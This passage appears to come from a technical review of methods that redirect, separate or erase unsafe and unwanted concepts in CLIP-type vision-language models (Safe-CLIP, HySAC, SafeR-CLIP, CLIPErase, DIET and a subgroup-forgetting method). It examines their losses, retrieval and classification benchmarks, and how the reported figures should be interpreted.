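| Preservation, within a modality | safe caption; safe image | the same caption; the same image | cosine |
| Preservation, across modalities | safe caption; safe image | safe image; safe caption | contrastive |

The contrastive losses have the form of CLIP's original training loss, so each input must match its own target better than the other targets in the batch. The cosine losses only pull matching pairs together. For a single quadruplet, the cosine loss for redirection is

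$$-\cos(\mathcal{T}(t^\star),\mathcal{T}_0(t))-\cos(\mathcal{V}(v^\star),\mathcal{V}_0(v))$$

and training minimises its average over the batch. Unlike the forgetting loss in the hamburger experiment, this one gives an unsafe caption a definite place to go.

### Finding the safe counterpart

In their main test, Poppi and colleagues used unsafe captions to search a gallery of safe and unsafe images. The correct answer was the safe image from the same quadruplet as the caption. This image ranked first for 2.0% of captions with the original CLIP (ViT-L/14) and 8.0% with Safe-CLIP. When unsafe images were the queries and the gallery held captions, the share of queries with the correct answer ranked first (R@1) rose from 4.5% to 19.1%. The share with the correct answer in the top ten (R@10) rose by more percentage points, from 24.8% to 46.9% for caption queries and from 32.9% to 62.9% for image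 queries.

The fine-tuned model also did better when the caption and all the images were safe, ranking the right photograph first in 45.9% of cases, compared with 36.8% for the original CLIP. This is probably because it was trained on COCO-style data. A variant trained only on the safe half of the data reached 49.9%, so redirection seems to have lowered accuracy by about 4 points, a drop that a comparison with the original CLIP would not show. The same variant found the safe counterpart of an unsafe caption only 1.6% of the time, so the fine-tuned model's gain on that task comes from the redirection losses.

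Both redirection losses matter, but their effects differ between caption and image queries. Removing the cosine losses left R@1 at 8.2% for unsafe captions but lowered it to 13.7% for unsafe images. The method also raised R@1 on a larger model, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, from 1.5% to 13.6% for captions and from 4.9% to 20.8% for images.

These figures alone don't establish Poppi and colleagues' conclusion that their method makes CLIP less likely to return inappropriate material. If the safe counterpart comes first for 8.0% of captions, the top result for the other 92% could be either another harmless photograph that suits the caption just as well or the unsafe image that the caption describes.

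### Scoring the same list for the unsafe image

In *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models*, Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues (2025), a team that partly overlaps with the earlier one, re-tested Safe-CLIP on ViSU with the same mixed gallery. They also counted how often the matching unsafe item came first, which the earlier test had not reported. Together with the scores for the safe counterpart, this figure accounts for much of what appears at the top of the list.

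| Item in first place | Caption query, CLIP | Caption query, Safe-CLIP | Image query, CLIP | Image query, Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching unsafe item | 68.4% | 47.7% | 67.1% | 32.1% |
| Safe counterpart | 2.0% | 8.0% | 4.6% | 19.1% |
| Any other item | 29.6% | 44.3% | 28.3% | 48.8% |

(The last row is the remainder. The re-test gives 4.6% where the earlier figure was 4.5%.)

For captions, Safe-CLIP moved the matching unsafe image out of first place in a net total of about 21 of every 100 cases. Only 6 of those places went to the safe counterpart. The rest went to other images, and the results don't show how many of these were safe. Safe-CLIP roughly quadrupled the safe counterpart's score, but the unsafe match was still about six times as likely as the safe counterpart to come first.

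When the gallery held only unsafe images, Safe-CLIP ranked the matching image first for 58.0% of captions, compared with 73.1% for the original CLIP. In the mixed gallery, Safe-CLIP's figure fell to 47.7%, so a safe image must have displaced the matching one for the other 10.3% of captions. Safe-CLIP therefore ranked an unsafe image first in the mixed gallery for at least 47.7% and at most 89.7% of captions.

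An unsafe caption and its image usually share a harmless setting too, which may be enough to find the right image among 5,000, so the 58.0% does not directly measure how much knowledge of harm remains in the model. The original CLIP finds 36.8% of safe photographs from captions that contain nothing unsafe. The mixed gallery is a somewhat better test because the safe counterpart may share the setting, but as the pizza example shows, it often shares little else.

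### Why redirected pairs still match

The survival of unsafe matches is partly an expected result of the training. None of the four losses compares an unsafe caption with its unsafe image, so nothing pushes the two apart. Each moves separately towards its safe version, and the safe versions match each other.

Suppose that redirection worked perfectly. Then $\mathcal{T}(t^\star)=\mathcal{T}_0(t)$ and $\mathcal{V}(v^\star)=\mathcal{V}_0(v)$, which gives

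$$\cos(\mathcal{T}(t^\star),\mathcal{V}(v^\star))=\cos(\mathcal{T}_0(t),\mathcal{V}_0(v))$$

In a perfect model, the caption about the severed hand would match its picture exactly as well as the pizza caption matched the pizza photograph in the original CLIP. This model would still find the right image in a gallery of unsafe images 36.8% of the time, which is the original CLIP's score for safe pairs. On unsafe pairs, the original CLIP scores 73.1% and Safe-CLIP scores 58.0%, so by this measure Safe-CLIP has come less than half of the distance from the original CLIP to the perfect model.

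The same reasoning limits the score for the safe counterpart, so 100% is the wrong benchmark for this kind of method. In the mixed gallery, every unsafe image would have the same embedding as its safe counterpart, so the two would tie. If ties were broken at random, each would come first for about 18% of captions. For image queries the figure is about 20%, and Safe-CLIP's 19.1% is already close to it.

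All this assumes that the search engine uses both altered encoders. In that case, redirection could make unsafe images turn up in harmless searches, because their embeddings match those of harmless images. Someone looking for a pizza might get the severed hand. A test with safe queries and a mixed gallery would reveal this problem, but neither paper reports one. A developer could probably avoid it by indexing the images with the original encoder and using the altered text encoder only for queries, which is the combination that the contrastive redirection loss trains.

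### Real photographs

ViSU's unsafe images are synthetic, so Poppi and colleagues ran a second test with 1,000 real images from each of three sources. The first two, the training data of NudeNet (a nudity detector) and a list of NSFW web addresses, contain only nudity and pornography. The third, the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), covers harm, inequality, discrimination and other negative concepts. The safe part of the gallery was 10,000 random images from LAION-400M, a collection of web images.

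The text queries were ViSU's unsafe captions, matched by topic to the image source. Captions about sex and nudity were paired with NudeNet and the web addresses, and the rest with SMID. A real photograph has no designated safe counterpart, so the score is the share of queries for which an unsafe item ranked first. For image queries, the gallery contained unsafe ViSU captions and 10,000 random captions.

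| Unsafe source | Caption query, CLIP | Caption query, Safe-CLIP | Fall | Image query, CLIP | Image query, Safe-CLIP | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 57.1% | 8.4% | 48.7 | 65.6% | 28.8% | 36.8 |
| Web addresses | 55.2% | 9.8% | 45.4 | 57.4% | 24.7% | 32.7 |
| SMID | 47.8% | 16.7% | 31.1 | 41.4% | 34.5% | 6.9 |

The method worked much less well on SMID, the source with the widest range of harms, where unsafe results fell by 31.1 points for images and 6.9 points for text. This contradicts Poppi and colleagues' statement, which also appears in the peer-reviewed version, that unsafe results fell by more than 45 points for images and more than 30 points for text in all three settings.

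The share of unsafe items in the gallery gives a baseline for judging the SMID figures. For caption queries, 1,000 of the 11,000 images are unsafe, so picking at random would return an unsafe image 9.1% of the time. Safe-CLIP's results for nudity are close to that rate, while its 16.7% for SMID is nearly twice as high.

For image queries, the gallery depends on the image source. If the 5,000 test captions are spread evenly over the 20 categories, about 500 concern sex or nudity and about 4,500 concern everything else. Random picking would return an unsafe caption 5% of the time with the first two sources but 31% of the time with SMID. Safe-CLIP's 34.5% on SMID looks like the worst figure in its column but is close to chance, while its 28.8% on NudeNet is about six times chance. The original CLIP wasn't far above chance on SMID either, which left little room for improvement.

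The real-image test gave far lower rates of unsafe results than the re-test on ViSU, where at least 47.7% of captions returned an unsafe image. The results are compatible because the galleries differ. Half of the ViSU gallery is unsafe, and every query has an unsafe image made from its exact words. Among the real photographs, one in eleven is unsafe and none was made for the query. The real-image test is therefore closer to an ordinary search engine, where most images are harmless, while the ViSU test is closer to a search by someone who knows that a particular unsafe picture is there and can describe it.

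### A different baseline for the same CLIP

Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues repeated the test, again using 1,000 images from each of the same three sources and 10,000 safe images from LAION-400M. They reported the share of safe results, so their figures for caption queries are converted below to the share of unsafe results for comparison with the earlier ones.

| Unsafe source | CLIP, first test | CLIP, repeat | Safe-CLIP, first test | Safe-CLIP, repeat |
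|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 57.1% | 21.8% | 8.4% | 7.4% |
| Web addresses | 55.2% | 20.3% | 9.8% | 7.4% |
| SMID | 47.8% | 44.8% | 16.7% | 16.6% |

The unaltered CLIP is the same model in both papers, but it appears much safer on nudity in the second because the queries changed. The first test matched unsafe captions to each image source by topic, whereas in the repeat Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues used all 5,000 unsafe captions with every source. No picture of nudity suits a caption about theft, so CLIP usually returns a harmless image instead. The SMID figure barely changed because about nine tenths of the captions already belonged to its topics.

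Safe-CLIP's own figures are nearly the same in both tests, but on NudeNet it lowered the share of unsafe results by 48.7 percentage points in the first test and 14.4 in the repeat, mainly because the baselines differed. A reduction is therefore hard to interpret without its baseline, and baselines from different papers aren't comparable unless the queries also match.

The two papers' results for image queries are similar. CLIP returned an unsafe caption for 65.6% of the NudeNet images in the first test and 66.7% in the repeat, although the repeat included roughly ten times as many unsafe captions. The additional captions were about other harms, and a caption about vandalism, for example, is rarely the closest match for an image of nudity.

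### Keeping unsafe content in a region of its own

The re-test of Safe-CLIP was part of an argument for encoding the difference between safe and unsafe content explicitly, instead of hiding it. Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues train a model, HySAC (Hyperbolic Safety-Aware CLIP), to do this. It places unsafe content in a separate region of the embedding space, so a search engine can move a query away from that region or towards it.

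The space is hyperbolic, which means that the room available grows exponentially with distance from the origin. This suits hierarchies, since a few general concepts can sit near the centre and their many special cases further out. CLIP's embeddings all have length one, so distance from the origin carries no information there. HySAC uses it to encode safety. Each point $p$ has spatial coordinates $\tilde{p}$ and one extra coordinate $p_0=\sqrt{1/\kappa+\lVert\tilde{p}\rVert^2}$, where $\kappa$ sets the curvature, and the distance between two points is

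$$d(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}\cosh^{-1}\big(\kappa\,(p_0q_0-\tilde{p}\cdot\tilde{q})\big)$$

The model uses this distance in place of the cosine, so the closest items come first.

Training places the items in each ViSU quadruplet at increasing distances from the origin, in the order safe caption, safe image, unsafe caption, unsafe image. The rationale is that a caption is more general than a picture of what it describes, and that an unsafe scene is a special case of a safe one. The second idea is doubtful for a pair such as a pizza and a severed hand, but the ordering can serve as a safety label even if the hierarchy doesn't make sense.

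Two sets of losses produce the arrangement. Contrastive losses match captions with images in all four combinations of safe and unsafe, including unsafe captions with unsafe images, which Safe-CLIP's losses leave out. Entailment losses handle the hierarchy. Each general item q projects a cone outwards, with a half-angle of

$$\omega(q)=\sin^{-1}\left(\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{\kappa}\,\lVert\tilde{q}\rVert}\right)$$

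and its special case p should lie inside it. If p lies at an angle $\phi$ from the axis of the cone, the penalty is $\max(0,\phi-\eta\,\omega(q))$, where $\eta$ widens or narrows the cone. With $\kappa=1$, the half-angle is 30 degrees for an item whose spatial part has length 0.4 and about 14 degrees at length 0.8, so more specific items have narrower cones. The losses place the safe image in the cone of its caption, the unsafe caption in the cone of the safe image, and the unsafe image in the cone of the unsafe caption.

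At search time, HySAC moves the query's embedding along the line between it and the origin until it reaches a set distance from the origin. That distance depends on the average distance of the desired content. To get safe results from an unsafe query, HySAC moves the embedding towards the origin. In the published examples, as an unsafe image moved towards the origin, the closest captions changed from unsafe to safe but kept the same general subject.

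| Test on ViSU (R@1) | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | HySAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe caption, safe images only | 36.8% | 45.9% | 49.8% |
| Unsafe caption, safe counterpart correct | 2.0% | 8.0% | 30.5% |
| Unsafe image, safe counterpart correct | 4.6% | 19.1% | 42.1% |
| Unsafe caption, unsafe match correct | 68.4% | 47.7% | 81.1% |
| Unsafe image, unsafe match correct | 67.1% | 32.1% | 80.5% |

All rows but the first use mixed galleries. HySAC leads in all of these, and its two scores for unsafe captions add up to 111.6%, which would be impossible with a single sorted list. Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues moved HySAC's query towards the safe region for one score and towards the unsafe region for the other, but left the query unchanged for CLIP and Safe-CLIP. HySAC's two scores therefore show how well it retrieves when the operator has chosen safe or unsafe results, a choice Safe-CLIP doesn't offer.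 Separating the two kinds of content also lets HySAC exceed the 18 to 20% that perfect redirection would reach in this test.

HySAC's ability to retrieve safe items depends mostly on its hierarchy. Without the loss that ties unsafe captions to safe images, R@1 for the safe counterpart of a caption fell from 30.5% to 1.4%. Hyperbolic geometry alone achieves little, since a version of Safe-CLIP trained in hyperbolic space scored 5.1%, less than the original Safe-CLIP. A version of HySAC in Euclidean space scored 2.1%. R@1 is also sensitive to the width of the cones. When $\eta$ rose from 1 to 1.25, R@1 for image queries fell from 42.1% to 3.6%, though R@10 fell only from 73.3% to 63.3%. HySAC may therefore need retuning for every new dataset.

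With real photographs, HySAC's lead over Safe-CLIP was smaller and inconsistent. HySAC returned unsafe images for 3.8% of caption queries on NudeNet and 6.1% on the web addresses, compared with 7.4% on both for Safe-CLIP. On SMID it did worse than Safe-CLIP, with 19.9% against 16.6%. But when the SMID images were the queries, HySAC returned unsafe captions for only 2.1% of them, compared with 34.4% for Safe-CLIP.

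Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues point out that moving a query inwards may make the results less relevant. They say they could not measure this because no dataset pairs real unsafe images with safe alternatives. The safety score does not measure relevance, so a search engine that returned the same safe image for every unsafe query would score 100%.

### Scores by category

Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues also merged ViSU's 20 categories into seven types of harm and reported R@1 for the safe counterpart in each. Their figures for caption queries are below. The number of original categories in each group comes from the supplement to *Safe-CLIP*.

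| Group | Original categories | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | HySAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 1 | 4.1% | 13.8% | 66.5% |
| Hate | 1 | 5.2% | 15.9% | 64.6% |
| Harassment | 1 | 6.0% | 14.9% | 61.0% |
| Sexual | 2 | 2.3% | 10.6% | 50.7% |
| Shocking | 3 | 2.3% | 12.2% | 53.8% |
| Illegal activity | 5 | 3.0% | 11.3% | 44.9% |
| Violence | 7 | 2.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| Whole test set | 20 | 2.0% | 8.0% | 30.5% |

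The differences between categories, such as HySAC's higher score for self-harm than for violence, may reflect little more than the size of the gallery searched. Every category scores higher than the whole test set, for all three models, so the overall score can't be an average of the category scores. Each category probably had its own gallery, containing only its own items. In a smaller gallery, the correct item has fewer other items to outrank, so it comes first more often, and the scores do mostly fall as the categories get larger. A fair comparison would give every category the same number of items.

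### The case against unlearning

Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues object to unlearning on principle, as well as for its lower scores. They argue that making a model ignore unsafe content hides its flaws instead of addressing them. In their view, it also makes the model worse at telling safe content from unsafe, which content moderators need it to do, and makes biases and gaps in the training harder to find. They prefer a model that recognises unsafe content and lets the user or operator decide what to do with it, an approach they call awareness.

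The argument is strong for moderation. A filter has to recognise what it blocks, and a model that gave a violent image the embedding of a peaceful one could not do that. The argument is weaker where the developer doesn't control how others use the model. Poppi and colleagues count it as an advantage of Safe-CLIP that its protection is in the weights, so nobody can switch it off by editing the code that runs the model. HySAC uses such code to move queries. Its makers plan to release it without support for moving queries towards unsafe regions, but the paper gives the formula, and anyone with the weights could add that support.

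They reply, correctly, that people can misuse any vision-language model, including the original CLIP, and that an operator can block unsafe results entirely. But HySAC finds the matching unsafe image for 81.1% of captions, compared with 68.4% for the original CLIP, so it may be the better tool for someone seeking unsafe images. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the test items came from the same generators as the training data. Neither paper measures how well the models find a particular real unsafe photograph from its description.

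## Classification tests and the loss of other abilities

Zero-shot classification is a retrieval test with a small gallery of texts, one per class, such as "a photo of an apple". CLIP compares an image with every text and picks the class whose text has the highest cosine similarity to the image. To score an erasure, researchers report classification accuracy, which should fall on images from the forgotten class but not on images from the retained classes.

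Low accuracy on the forgotten class shows only that another label scored higher. Suppose a photograph of an apple has a cosine similarity of 0.27 with the apple text and 0.25 with the pear text. If erasure lowers the first to 0.24, CLIP labels the photograph a pear. If this happens with every photograph of an apple, accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, even though "apple" is still the second choice each time. If "pear" is then removed from the list of classes, CLIP labels the photographs correctly again.

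### CLIPErase

Yang and colleagues use this test as their main evidence for CLIPErase, which fine-tunes both encoders with a loss of three terms. The forgetting term is the average cosine similarity of the $N_f$ matching pairs in the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{FM}=\frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{n=1}^{N_f} x_n\cdot y_n$$

where $x_n$ and $y_n$ are the embeddings of an image and its text. The retention term, $\mathcal{L}_{RM}$, is CLIP's original training loss computed on the retain set. The consistency term compares the altered model with the original on the $N_r$ pairs in the retain set:

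$$\mathcal{L}_{CM}=\frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{n=1}^{N_r}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_o^{img}\,\|\,p_u^{img}\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_o^{txt}\,\|\,p_u^{txt}\big)\right]$$

Here a softmax function turns each embedding into a probability distribution, $p_o$ for the original model and $p_u$ for the altered one. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far $p_u$ departs from $p_o$. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{RM}+3\mathcal{L}_{FM}+3\mathcal{L}_{CM}$.

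Yang and colleagues compared CLIPErase with several older methods on CIFAR-100. Gradient ascent only raises the error on the forget set, while gradient difference also trains on the retain set.

| CIFAR-100 accuracy | Forgotten | Retained |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 86.1% | 72.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| Gradient difference | 0.0% | 90.0% |
| CLIPErase | 0.0% | 91.0% |

According to the paper's text, gradient difference leaves some accuracy on the forgotten class, but the results table shows 0.0%, so CLIPErase leads this simpler method by only one point. The text and table also differ on Conceptual 12M, a large set of web images with captions. Accuracy is 0.7% on forgotten classes and 97.1% on retained ones in the table, but 0.3% and 94.8% in the text. The erasure succeeded by this measure with either set of figures.

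Retained accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 72.9% to 91.0%, whereas a method that only preserved CLIP's abilities would have left it unchanged. It probably rose because the retention term trains the model on CIFAR-100 images of the same classes that the test uses. The test is therefore no longer zero-shot, and the 91.0% mainly measures how well the model learned this dataset.

Yang and colleagues' ablation, which added the terms one at a time, complicates this explanation. With the forgetting term alone, accuracy was 18.6% on the forgotten class and 64.1% on the others. Adding the retention term changed these figures to 9.4% and 73.1%, and then adding the consistency term changed them to 0.0% and 90.8%. Nearly all of the gain over the original model's 72.9% therefore came from the consistency term, which is odd because that term pulls the model towards the original. Gradient difference reached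 90.0% without any such term. The consistency term may also be very weak. If the softmax runs over the 512 coordinates of a unit-length embedding, the divergence is only about 0.001 even when the embedding has rotated by 60 degrees.

CLIPErase seems to preserve other abilities less well on Flickr30K, where the researchers erased a single concept and tested retrieval in both directions.

| Flickr30K, R@1 | Images, forgotten | Images, retained | Captions, forgotten | Captions, retained |
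|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 28.6% | 22.8% | 25.0% | 19.1% |
| Gradient difference | 2.7% | 16.3% | 2.1% | 14.1% |
| CLIPErase | 3.4% | 17.7% | 2.4% | 13.8% |

After CLIPErase was applied, CLIP lost 22% of its correct first results for retained images and 28% for retained captions. In caption searches, gradient difference did slightly better than CLIPErase on both the forgotten and the retained pairs. On BLIP, another vision-language model, CLIPErase lowered accuracy on the forgotten class from 100% to 0%, but it also lowered accuracy on the retained data from 97.1% to 83.1%.

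### Accuracy outside the training dataset

A model's accuracy on the retained classes can rise while it loses nearly all its other abilities. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows this with one of its baselines, a CLIP model fine-tuned on every class except airplanes in CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset related to CIFAR-100. The training had no forgetting term, but accuracy on airplanes still fell from 81.3% to 0.0%, while accuracy on the other nine classes rose from 70.4% to 92.6%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell from 59.8% to 0.3%.

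This ruined model looks like a near-perfect erasure on the usual two scores, which are similar to CLIPErase's 0.0% and 91.0%. CLIPErase probably did less damage, because a generator that used its text encoder still drew the other objects in a prompt. But nobody could have detected such a collapse from the two CIFAR-100 accuracies alone.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also test on datasets that play no part in the erasure. Their aim is to forget a subgroup within a class, for example Disney's Mickey Mouse but not the versions drawn by the public. They work without CLIP's original training data, in three stages:

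1. *Forgetting.* They look for layers of the image encoder that matter much more for the forget set than for a small retain set of similar images. For each layer they compute the average squared gradient of the image-text similarity on both sets and divide the first by the second. They then train low-rank adapters in the layers with the highest ratios to lower the cosine similarity of the forget set.
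2. *Reminding.* They fine-tune on the retain set, after slightly changing its images so that their statistics resemble those of CLIP's original training data.
3. *Restoring.* They average the weights of the altered model with those of the original, using a small calibration set to choose the proportions.

In one experiment, the target was the marmoset, and three other kinds of monkey formed the retain set. The forgetting stage used the same coarse label for every image, so the model had to stop matching marmosets to that label while still matching the other monkeys to it.

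| Test images | Original | Gradient ascent | Fine-tuning on the retain set | Three-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marmosets | 51.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Other monkeys | 54.7% | 0.9% | 87.1% | 50.2% |
| All of ImageNet | 59.8% | 32.2% | 25.6% | 54.5% |
| Food | 60.9% | 22.9% | 17.4% | 62.9% |
| ObjectNet | 68.9% | 22.1% | 19.6% | 45.2% |

Using gradient ascent to erase marmosets also erased the model's ability to recognize the other monkeys. The three-stage method preserved most other abilities but cut accuracy by a third on ObjectNet, a deliberately difficult set of object photographs.

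Much of what survives comes from averaging with the original weights. The researchers varied the proportions for a model that had forgotten the CIFAR-10 airplanes. (Their formula attaches the coefficient to the altered model, but the results make sense only if it is the share of the original.)

| Share of original weights | Airplanes | Retained CIFAR-10 classes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 22.7% | 1.0% |
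| 0.5 | 2.4% | 42.7% | 22.4% |
| 0.65 | 8.8% | 63.2% | 41.2% |
| 0.9 | 68.8% | 78.7% | 60.5% |

At a share of 0.1, the model can no longer recognise airplanes or nearly anything in ImageNet. At 0.9, its accuracy has recovered on ImageNet but also on airplanes, which the original model recognised 69.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.65, which reduced ImageNet accuracy by about a third from the original 62.3%. No share in the table gives both low accuracy on airplanes and full accuracy on ImageNet.

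### Forgetting without retained images

Both methods described so far need images of what the model should keep, which a developer may not have. *DIET* (Kunananthaseelan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs only 16 images of each concept to forget and the names of the classes to keep. The method changes only the image encoder, using low-rank adapters.

DIET maps embeddings into the Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space in which the points at infinity form the surface of a ball of radius 1. Kunananthaseelan and colleagues reason that an embedding pushed towards infinity will have a negligible influence on the model. For each retained class, they encode a text such as "a photo of a sphynx" and place it at the surface as a target. Since every point inside the ball is infinitely far from the surface, they can't minimise the ordinary distance. Instead they use the Busemann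 function

$$\delta_p(z)=\log\frac{\lVert p-z\rVert^2}{1-\lVert z\rVert^2}$$

for an image at point z and a target p. It is 0 at the centre of the ball, about -1.1 halfway to the target and about 1.1 halfway to the opposite side, so minimising it moves the image towards the target. An optimal transport step assigns images to targets at the lowest total cost, and another term keeps each image away from the remaining targets.

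In effect, DIET trains the image encoder to give forgotten images the wrong name. Moving the embeddings toward infinity may itself contribute little, because classification by cosine similarity depends only on an embedding's direction, not its distance from the origin. An ablation is consistent with this reading. When the researchers replaced the class names with random points on the surface, 27.7% of the forgotten flowers still got the right label, compared with 6.1% for DIET. On Caltech101, a set of general objects, the figures were 51.9% and 16.1%.

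The main test used four datasets, covering flowers, pet breeds, cars and dishes, with five randomly chosen concepts to forget in each. The table gives averages over all four. GS-LoRA uses gradient ascent with low-rank adapters, and SalUn changes the weights that matter most for the forget set.

| Method | Retained images used | Forgotten concepts | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 79.1% | 77.8% |
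| GS-LoRA | yes | 0.1% | 71.8% |
| GS-LoRA | no | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| SalUn | yes | 30.1% | 63.5% |
| SalUn | no | 23.4% | 43.5% |
| DIET | no | 8.1% | 69.0% |

Without retained images, GS-LoRA destroyed the model, and images of the other classes also lost their similarity to their texts, presumably because the easiest way to separate 16 images from a text is to move all images away from all texts. DIET avoided this using only the names of the retained classes. The paper's "3.79% drop" compared with GS-LoRA with retained images is a relative figure, equal to 2.7 percentage points. The researchers searched for the best-performing settings before reporting results, which presumably required some images of retained classes, so a developer who had none might do worse.

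A small drop in the similarity between an image and its text can change the label the image receives. For the Shiba Inu, one of the forgotten breeds, DIET lowered the average cosine similarity by only about 0.1, while GS-LoRA drove it down to -0.47, an inversion like the one in the hamburger experiment. Yet DIET reduced average accuracy on the forgotten breeds from 83.3% to 3.5%, because other breeds score almost as high and a small shift puts one of them ahead. Kunananthaseelan and colleagues acknowledge that DIET weakens the link between image and text without eliminating it, and they consider it unsuitable where the law or ethics demands complete separation.

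### From apples to unsafe concepts

All three studies erased harmless things that are easy to label. CIFAR-100 has a class called "apple", each image has one correct label, and no retained image is labelled "apple". Unsafe content is rarely so easy to label. One caption in ViSU describes robbers breaking into a house and stealing valuables, but it does not contain "theft" or the name of any other category in the dataset. Testing the label "theft" shows how that word ranks against the other labels on the list, which may be a poor guide to whether the model recognises the scene.

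Classification tests also handle context poorly. If an image shows a vase of flowers next to a handgun and the classes are everyday objects, "vase" is a correct answer both before and after the erasure, so the score cannot change. The researcher could add "handgun" to the list, but a handgun in a museum is harmless, so a model that stops recognizing handguns might have lost a useful ability. The marmoset experiment is the closest of these tests to the real task because it separates similar images that share a label. Its gradient ascent baseline suggests that trying to erase nudity could also damage a model's ability to recognize medical photographs or pictures of swimmers.

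Forgetting may not spread far beyond the training examples. After Zhang and colleagues erased the airplanes in CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels, the model's accuracy on them fell from 81.3% to 7.6%. Its accuracy on ImageNet's photographs of airplanes fell only from 53.6% to 49.8%. The researchers count this as precise forgetting, since they wanted to erase a group of images and not the whole concept. For unsafe content it would be a failure, because a model trained to forget synthetic violence could get an excellent erasure score on synthetic images and still recognise real violence.

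Zhang and colleagues got a more encouraging result by averaging the weights of three models, which had been made to forget ships, airplanes and cats respectively. The merged model scored below 6% on each of the three classes and kept much of its accuracy on the others. A developer could perhaps erase a broad concept in the same way, after first listing the narrow concepts it includes. Yang and colleagues name the lack of benchmarks designed for multimodal unlearning as a key limitation of their work.

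### What redirection costs

For methods that target unsafe content, accuracy on ordinary classes measures how much the model's other abilities suffer. *SafeR-CLIP* reports average accuracy over 11 datasets, including several versions of ImageNet and sets of flowers, cars, pets and textures. Its researchers retrained *Safe-CLIP* under the same settings as their own method and fine-tuned another model on only the safe half of the data.

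| Model | Average zero-shot accuracy | Change from original |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.3% | |
| Fine-tuned on safe data only | 67.3% | -7.0 points |
| *Safe-CLIP* | 52.2% | -22.1 points |
| *SafeR-CLIP* | 60.2% | -14.1 points |

The "22%" drop in the paper is therefore 22 percentage points, or about 30% of the original accuracy. The "8.0%" that *SafeR-CLIP* recovers is also in points, or a little over a third of the loss. On flowers alone, accuracy was 77.7% with the original model, 43.6% with *Safe-CLIP* and 52.3% with *SafeR-CLIP*.

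About 7 points of the drop come from fine-tuning on safe captions, before any redirection. *SafeR-CLIP* attributes part of the rest to the way *Safe-CLIP* chooses safe targets. Each unsafe caption has one fixed target, which is often a poor match. For example, the target for "A deadly looking gun on a table next to a child" is a caption about a bundt cake on a table next to fruit. The cosine similarity between the two captions is 0.46, while other safe captions about children at tables reach 0.65 to 0.67. The contrastive loss also pushes the unsafe image away from any of these better captions in the same batch, because it treats them as wrong answers.

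*SafeR-CLIP* replaces that loss with one that has a single wrong answer, the unsafe caption itself. In the notation used earlier for *Safe-CLIP*, the loss for an unsafe image $v^\star$ is

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(\cos(\mathcal{V}(v^\star),\mathcal{T}_0(t^\star))-\cos(\mathcal{V}(v^\star),\mathcal{T}_0(\hat t))\big)\Big)$$

where $t^\star$ is its unsafe caption and $\hat t$ a safe one. It falls as the image moves away from the unsafe caption and towards the safe one. A mirror-image formula covers unsafe captions.

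The other change is that $\hat t$ is now the safe caption closest to the unsafe one, chosen before training from all safe captions in the dataset using the original text encoder. Its image becomes the target image. The same targets are used in a cosine loss within each modality, as in *Safe-CLIP*. Training also starts with the pairs whose captions are most similar and adds harder ones later.

The ablation only partly supports the diagnosis. The new loss raised average accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%, using the closest safe captions as targets then raised it to 58.6%, and the gradual schedule raised it to 60.2%. Better targets therefore recovered 2.2 points of a 22-point drop. False negatives in the batch seem to have done more harm than the mismatched pairs, and neither accounts for most of the drop.

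### A benchmark with closer pairs

Because mismatched pairs also add noise to retrieval tests on ViSU, the researchers built NSFWCaps, a benchmark of 1,000 quadruplets of the same kind. They started from NoCaps, a captioning dataset with many objects that are rare or absent in COCO. A language model, Llama 3 70B, added something unsafe to each caption and left the rest unchanged, so that a train on the tracks became a train with a mangled body across the rails. An image generator then produced images of the unsafe scenes. The researchers used two detectors to remove images that did not look unsafe, and a separate CLIP-type model to select the closest caption pairs. That model gave safe and unsafe captions an average similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.62 in ViSU.

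The table lists the safety results alongside the accuracy reported above. The middle rows give R@1 for retrieving the safe counterpart of an unsafe query, where higher is better. The last two rows give the share of unsafe results when unsafe captions are used to search real photographs, where lower is better.

| Test | Original CLIP | *Safe-CLIP* | *SafeR-CLIP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average zero-shot accuracy | 74.3% | 52.2% | 60.2% |
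| ViSU, caption query | 2.8% | 14.5% | 27.9% |
| ViSU, image query | 5.5% | 23.8% | 24.6% |
| NSFWCaps, caption query | 3.8% | 35.4% | 79.5% |
| NSFWCaps, image query | 7.9% | 47.1% | 72.3% |
| Unsafe results, NudeNet | 99.6% | 43.1% | 27.0% |
| Unsafe results, SMID | 97.0% | 26.6% | 16.9% |

*SafeR-CLIP* does better than *Safe-CLIP* in every row, so the gain in accuracy did not reduce safety in these tests. The figures are comparable only within the table. The original CLIP returned unsafe images for 99.6% of queries here, compared with 57.1% and 21.8% in the two earlier NudeNet tests, which suggests that the set-up differs again.

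*SafeR-CLIP*'s 79.5% on NSFWCaps is higher than redirection alone could produce. As on ViSU, perfect redirection would leave safe and unsafe images tied, so the safe image would come first about half as often as it does for a safe caption. *Safe-CLIP* is close to that level, with 35.4% for unsafe captions and 76.6% for safe ones. *SafeR-CLIP* scores 81.8% for safe captions and almost as much for unsafe ones, so unsafe images hardly ever rank above the safe ones. Its loss has probably pushed unsafe images away from their own captions as well as towards safe ones. The loss also lacks CLIP's factor of 100, so the push is nearly as strong when the safe caption already leads by 0.3 as when the two captions are tied.

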